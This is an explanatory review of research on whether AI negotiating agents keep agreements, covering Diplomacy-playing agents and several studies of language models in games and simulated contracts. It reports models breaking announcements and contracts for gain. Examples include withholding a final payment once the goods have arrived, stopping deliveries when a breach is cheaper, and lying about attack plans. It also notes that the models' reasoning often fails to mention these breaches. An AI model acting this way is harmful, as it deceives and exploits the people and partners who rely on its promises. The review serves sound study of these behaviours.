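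Even a slight gain from breaking contracts could start a slow decline in punishment. If some agents learned to break contracts late, the others would have more offenders to punish and would lose more by punishing them. An agent that stopped punishing would avoid that loss and still benefit when others punished, like the five bystanders who shared 0.17 in the example. Once Sanctioning Agents were no longer the majority, they might no longer beat the Deviators, and breaking contracts would become more attractive again.

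The readiness to punish could also fade unnoticed. As long as every player keeps its contracts, a Sanctioning Agent and a Baseline Negotiator play identically, so winning games does not preserve the difference between them. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports a similar decline among learning agents that could veto each other's proposals or stand aside. In one setting, after 100 repeated disputes, 18.6% of the learned responses called for a veto as punishment, compared with 38.8% in matched controls, while the rate of apparent consensus was 83.6% in both groups. The decline isn't inevitable, since it largely disappeared when the agents started with more optimistic estimates.

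One remedy is to stop relying on the players to punish each other. Kramár and colleagues mention courts as a human example, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) had already tried something similar at DeepMind with contracts, in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In their three-player game, two players could beat the third by giving each other chips, but each was tempted to take a chip and give nothing back. Learning agents without contracts stopped giving chips.

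Hughes and colleagues then let the agents sign contracts and had the game fine any agent that failed to keep one within six steps. The fine was 1 point, as much as an outright win, and no player had to give anything up to impose it. The agents learned to form alliances. However, an agent could also avoid fines by never signing, so the researchers had to push pairs of agents into contracts during training. The agents also gave fewer chips than when contracts were impossible to break.

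Kramár and colleagues also suggest having the same players meet over several games and giving them a system of trust and reputation, two changes that would work well together. At present, only the victim holds a grudge, and it ends with the game, so a player who breaks a contract on the way to winning loses nothing afterwards. If all six opponents remembered the breach and refused to deal with the offender in the next game, the offender would be like a lone silent player among six negotiators. Such a player wins about 6.3% of games by the earlier calculation for Propose-Choose, eight points below an equal share.

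The Learned Deviator gains only about 0.12 points per game from breaking contracts under that protocol, averaged over all its games. If it were shunned for one game for each game in which it broke a contract, its strategy would yield a net gain only if it broke contracts in fewer than about one game in 65.

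## Whether the result extends to other learning agents

Kramár and colleagues tested their agents one game at a time, with the neural networks frozen. Punishment might also keep agents truthful against other opponents in Diplomacy, or in other games and negotiations. It might also teach a learner a habit of keeping promises that lasts after the threat has gone. The researchers partly tested other opponents, but not other games or lasting habits.

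### Other opponents

The Conditional Deviator played against defensive agents in every mix of the two, but the Learned Deviator always played alone against six Sanctioning Agents. Breaking contracts would probably be more attractive to the Learned Deviator if it faced Binary Negotiators, which respond more mildly. A second Learned Deviator would leave fewer players to punish the first.

The agents in these games also chose their moves using half as many simulated actions and replies as in the earlier experiments, which makes the Learned Deviator's estimates of its gain and its partners' strength noisier. But all seven players shared the same networks, so the Learned Deviator could predict its partners unusually well. People, or programs with a different style of play, would be harder for it to predict.

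### Honest behavior without an honest agent

An obvious objection is that the Learned Deviator keeps its contracts only while breaking them wouldn't improve its chances of winning. Its two thresholds confirm this. The partners' power to retaliate, ψ, is the smaller of two chances that add up to at most one, so it can't exceed 0.5. If the threshold for the immediate gain φ is zero and the threshold for ψ is above 0.5, the agent breaks a contract at the first gain it finds. This makes it, in effect, a Conditional Deviator, which wins two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. If Kramár and colleagues had run their grid search against those trusting partners, the search would almost certainly have chosen thresholds that led to frequent betrayal.

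DeepMind's researchers could fairly reply that they never claimed to have made an honest agent. They describe their objective as understanding the conditions that foster truthful cooperation, and a condition can work whatever the agent's motive. A player who needs support for an attack on Paris doesn't need to know why another player gives it. But the truthfulness then depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent, so anyone who hopes to see it elsewhere would need to check that the surroundings are similar.

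The experiments can't show whether truthful behavior would continue after the punishment stopped. In a game against Baseline Negotiators, the tuned Learned Deviator would probably still keep most of its contracts, but only because its thresholds can't change. A proper test would need an agent that keeps learning after the punishers are gone.

### What other games would have to share

DeepMind's agents had advantages that most negotiators lack. They could simulate the result of any set of orders exactly and use a value function to estimate how much each player stood to gain or lose. Their contracts had a fixed format, so the agents could not disagree about what each side had promised. They saw every order after each turn, so nobody could hide a breach.

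Visibility matters a great deal. In the earlier example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was worthwhile if the probability *w* of another round was at least 0.5, but only because the partner noticed every betrayal. Suppose instead that the partner notices a betrayal with probability *d*. Steady cooperation is still worth 1/(1 − *w*), while betraying in every round until caught is worth

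2/(1 − *w*(1 − *d*))

Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is 1/(1 + *d*) or more. If the partner notices only one betrayal in ten, *w* has to be at least 0.91, so the players need to expect a much longer relationship.

The Learned Deviator also adapted to partners with a built-in response, who could not decide against retaliating when it would hurt them too much. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the frozen networks and the simple protocols, and leave hidden information as an open question.

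Anthony and colleagues, who built the underlying player in 2020, had warned that research of this kind could contribute to manipulative agents, but they also noted that Diplomacy is very abstract. The Conditional Deviator's success therefore doesn't prove that commercial negotiating software will cheat, nor does the Learned Deviator's good record prove that a threat of retaliation would stop such software from cheating.

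### Agents that had to learn to cooperate

In 2020, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that did learn while they played. They wanted to know whether such agents would form alliances by themselves, and began with very small games. In one, called Matching, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. If one player differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half a point each.

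If one player makes the same choice every time, the other two could both choose the opposite and get half a point each. But neither can gain by choosing the opposite first, because a player who does so alone gets nothing, and a player whose partner does so gets half a point whether or not they choose it too. The learning agents ended up matching the third player's choice, which gave everyone a third of a point. Hughes and colleagues then generated 1,000 random three-player games and found that 54% of them contained a dilemma of this kind for some behavior of the third player.

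The same thing happened in Hughes and colleagues' larger game, in which each player starts with five chips and must give one away or discard one on each turn. The player with the most chips at the end wins. Three independent learners soon discarded all their chips and tied. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another player's generosity, that player learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the win.

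This closely parallels the Learned Deviator, which also adapted to partners with a fixed response. It supports the idea that a learner will cooperate when its partners reliably reciprocate, but it also suggests that learners won't readily create such partners for themselves.

Contracts helped here too. Two learners that could sign binding contracts consistently shut out a third that could not, much as the Baseline Negotiators beat silent agents. Learning to use contracts was harder when agents could break them and pay a fine. An agent that has just started training acts more or less at random, so it breaks many of the contracts it signs, pays the fines and learns not to sign. Hughes and colleagues therefore had to push agents to sign contracts during training. Even then, the agents signed agreements to discard chips before they signed agreements to give them.

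These agents learned to avoid a penalty, as the Learned Deviator did. But the game imposed the fines, so the experiment doesn't show that learners would punish each other when doing so lowers their own reward.

### Language models with nothing to lose

Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta published in 2022, was an early example of a program that makes promises in ordinary language. It negotiates with people in English. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play two dozen games with it. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy, but it was weak at deception and persuasion. The games resemble DeepMind's experiments, but nobody varied how the players responded to a broken promise.

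Most later studies use simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine language models in six games, with groups of three to five players. They told each model which action it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, and instructed it to maximize its own payoff. The model then chose its real action in private. Each game lasted one round, with no penalty for breaking an announcement.

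The models broke 56.6% of their announcements on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assigned the announcements, so a model that broke one was not breaking a promise it had chosen to make. A model that chose its own announcements might keep more of them, because it could announce what it already planned to do.

The models did not break agreements every time they could gain by it. They did so 72.9% of the time when the breach would not hurt the group, but only 38.4% of the time when it would. A Conditional Deviator would not distinguish between these cases. However, the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the games rather than any concern for others.

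Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 breaches. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence about how the models decided. But it does suggest that searching a model's reasoning for mentions of betrayal would miss many breaches.

All this resembles the first half of DeepMind's finding, that agents often break agreements when they face no consequences. None of it is evidence about punishment.

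### Partners who walk away

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They placed language models in a simulated catering business, as either the customer or the supplier, and gave each one a contract to carry out over 11 weeks. The other party was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it, and then stopped paying or delivering, which is close to how a Binary Negotiator treats an offender.

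Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was a customer. It typically paid on time until it had received all the goods, then withheld the last payment.

Payments were due in odd-numbered weeks and deliveries in even-numbered ones, so the last payment was due a week after the last delivery. Skipping that payment was tempting because the supplier had nothing left to withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff was 366.1, about 6% more than the 343.8 averaged by a program that kept its contracts.

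The model playing the customer also complied on 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier, as one would expect from a customer that makes five of six payments. So a model can keep most of its obligations and still cheat in nine out of ten games.

Suppliers had less to gain at the end, because the last payment came after the last delivery. The results below are for suppliers facing the customer program that stopped paying after a breach.

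| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program designed to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Even the program designed to comply sometimes failed, because random prices and losses could make a delivery impossible. But difficulty doesn't explain most of the models' breaches, since they were about as common under easy contracts as under hard ones. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped because it judged that losing the payments was cheaper than doing the work. The Learned Deviator similarly compares what it can gain by breaking an agreement with what its partners can still do to it.

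Sajja and colleagues then told some models to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally, and told others that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. The rate of unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. No later contracts followed, so the models were responding to the prompt rather than to experience. The warning about future contracts may have worked because the models took the loss into account, or only because it hinted at how they should behave. It is hard to tell which, because the direct instruction also worked.

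The models also retaliated when the other side broke the contract first. They stopped complying in at least 89.5% of those games, without a built-in rule to do so. But stopping was also the most profitable response to a partner that never paid or delivered, so this experiment doesn't show that language models would sacrifice their own interests to hurt an offender, as a Sanctioning Agent does when it gives up some of its chance of winning.

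The study largely supports DeepMind's account of when betrayal happens, because the model that broke contracts most often usually waited until its partner could no longer respond. It also limits the more hopeful part of the finding, because the models still broke many contracts when their partner was certain to stop cooperating in response.

### Reputation

Kramár and colleagues suggested further remedies, including reputation. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with 20 GPT-5-mini agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* The agents managed industry and armies for up to 40 turns, and could attack neighbors to seize their industry. On each turn they announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some games, each agent also saw a record of how well its neighbors' past announcements had matched their actions.

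When the instructions didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements were false, compared with 65% when the instructions explicitly permitted it. The record of past truthfulness left the overall rate of false announcements about the same, but it made agents less likely to promise peace and then attack.

That kind of betrayal was already rare, at roughly 0.4% to 2% of all announcements, but the share of peace promises that agents broke could be higher. If only one announcement in ten promised peace, for example, 2% of all announcements would be a fifth of those promises. The researchers separately counted cases in which an agent named one target and attacked another, which also misleads the real victim. Explicit permission to lie doubled these cases from 17% to 34% of announcements.

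Many of the other false announcements were threats that the agent didn't carry out. A neighbor who prepares for an attack that never comes may waste some effort, but loses less than one who trusts a false promise of peace. A false announcement also isn't always a lie, because the agent may have changed its mind when the situation changed.

The record had a clearer effect on survival. The agents shared a natural resource, and everyone lost if they used it up. They used it up in 13% of games without the record and in none with it, although the number of attacks hardly changed. The study gives limited support to the idea that reputation discourages the most damaging betrayals, and it shows that a population can do better without becoming generally truthful or peaceful.

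### Contracts that enforce themselves

Another approach is to make promises impossible to break. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models cross a board of red and blue squares. A player must use a chip of the same color to enter a square, and each player starts with chips of only one color. Players can therefore promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves. A player who reaches the goal gets 5 points for every chip left over, so a player can gain points by breaking such a promise.

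The players failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises across six models and 80 boards. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of the failures were not betrayals, because the player had run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a pregame contract that named the squares for which each would supply chips. The game transferred those chips automatically, and a player who didn't have a promised chip got a final score of zero. The pair's combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player gained no significant advantage.

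This result supports DeepMind's earlier finding that agents do better when they can rely on each other's agreements. Agents bound by the contract resemble the Baseline Negotiators more than the Sanctioning Agents, because the contract prevents most breaches and doesn't depend on the victim to respond to them.

The wording of the contract also mattered. In another version, the players kept their agreement in ordinary language, and a separate language model read the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with the exact contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language ones.

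The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and usually neither covered enough for a player to finish. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer deals afterwards, often because they wrongly believed the contract already gave them what they needed. DeepMind's agents could not make this mistake, because each of their contracts specified exactly which actions it allowed.
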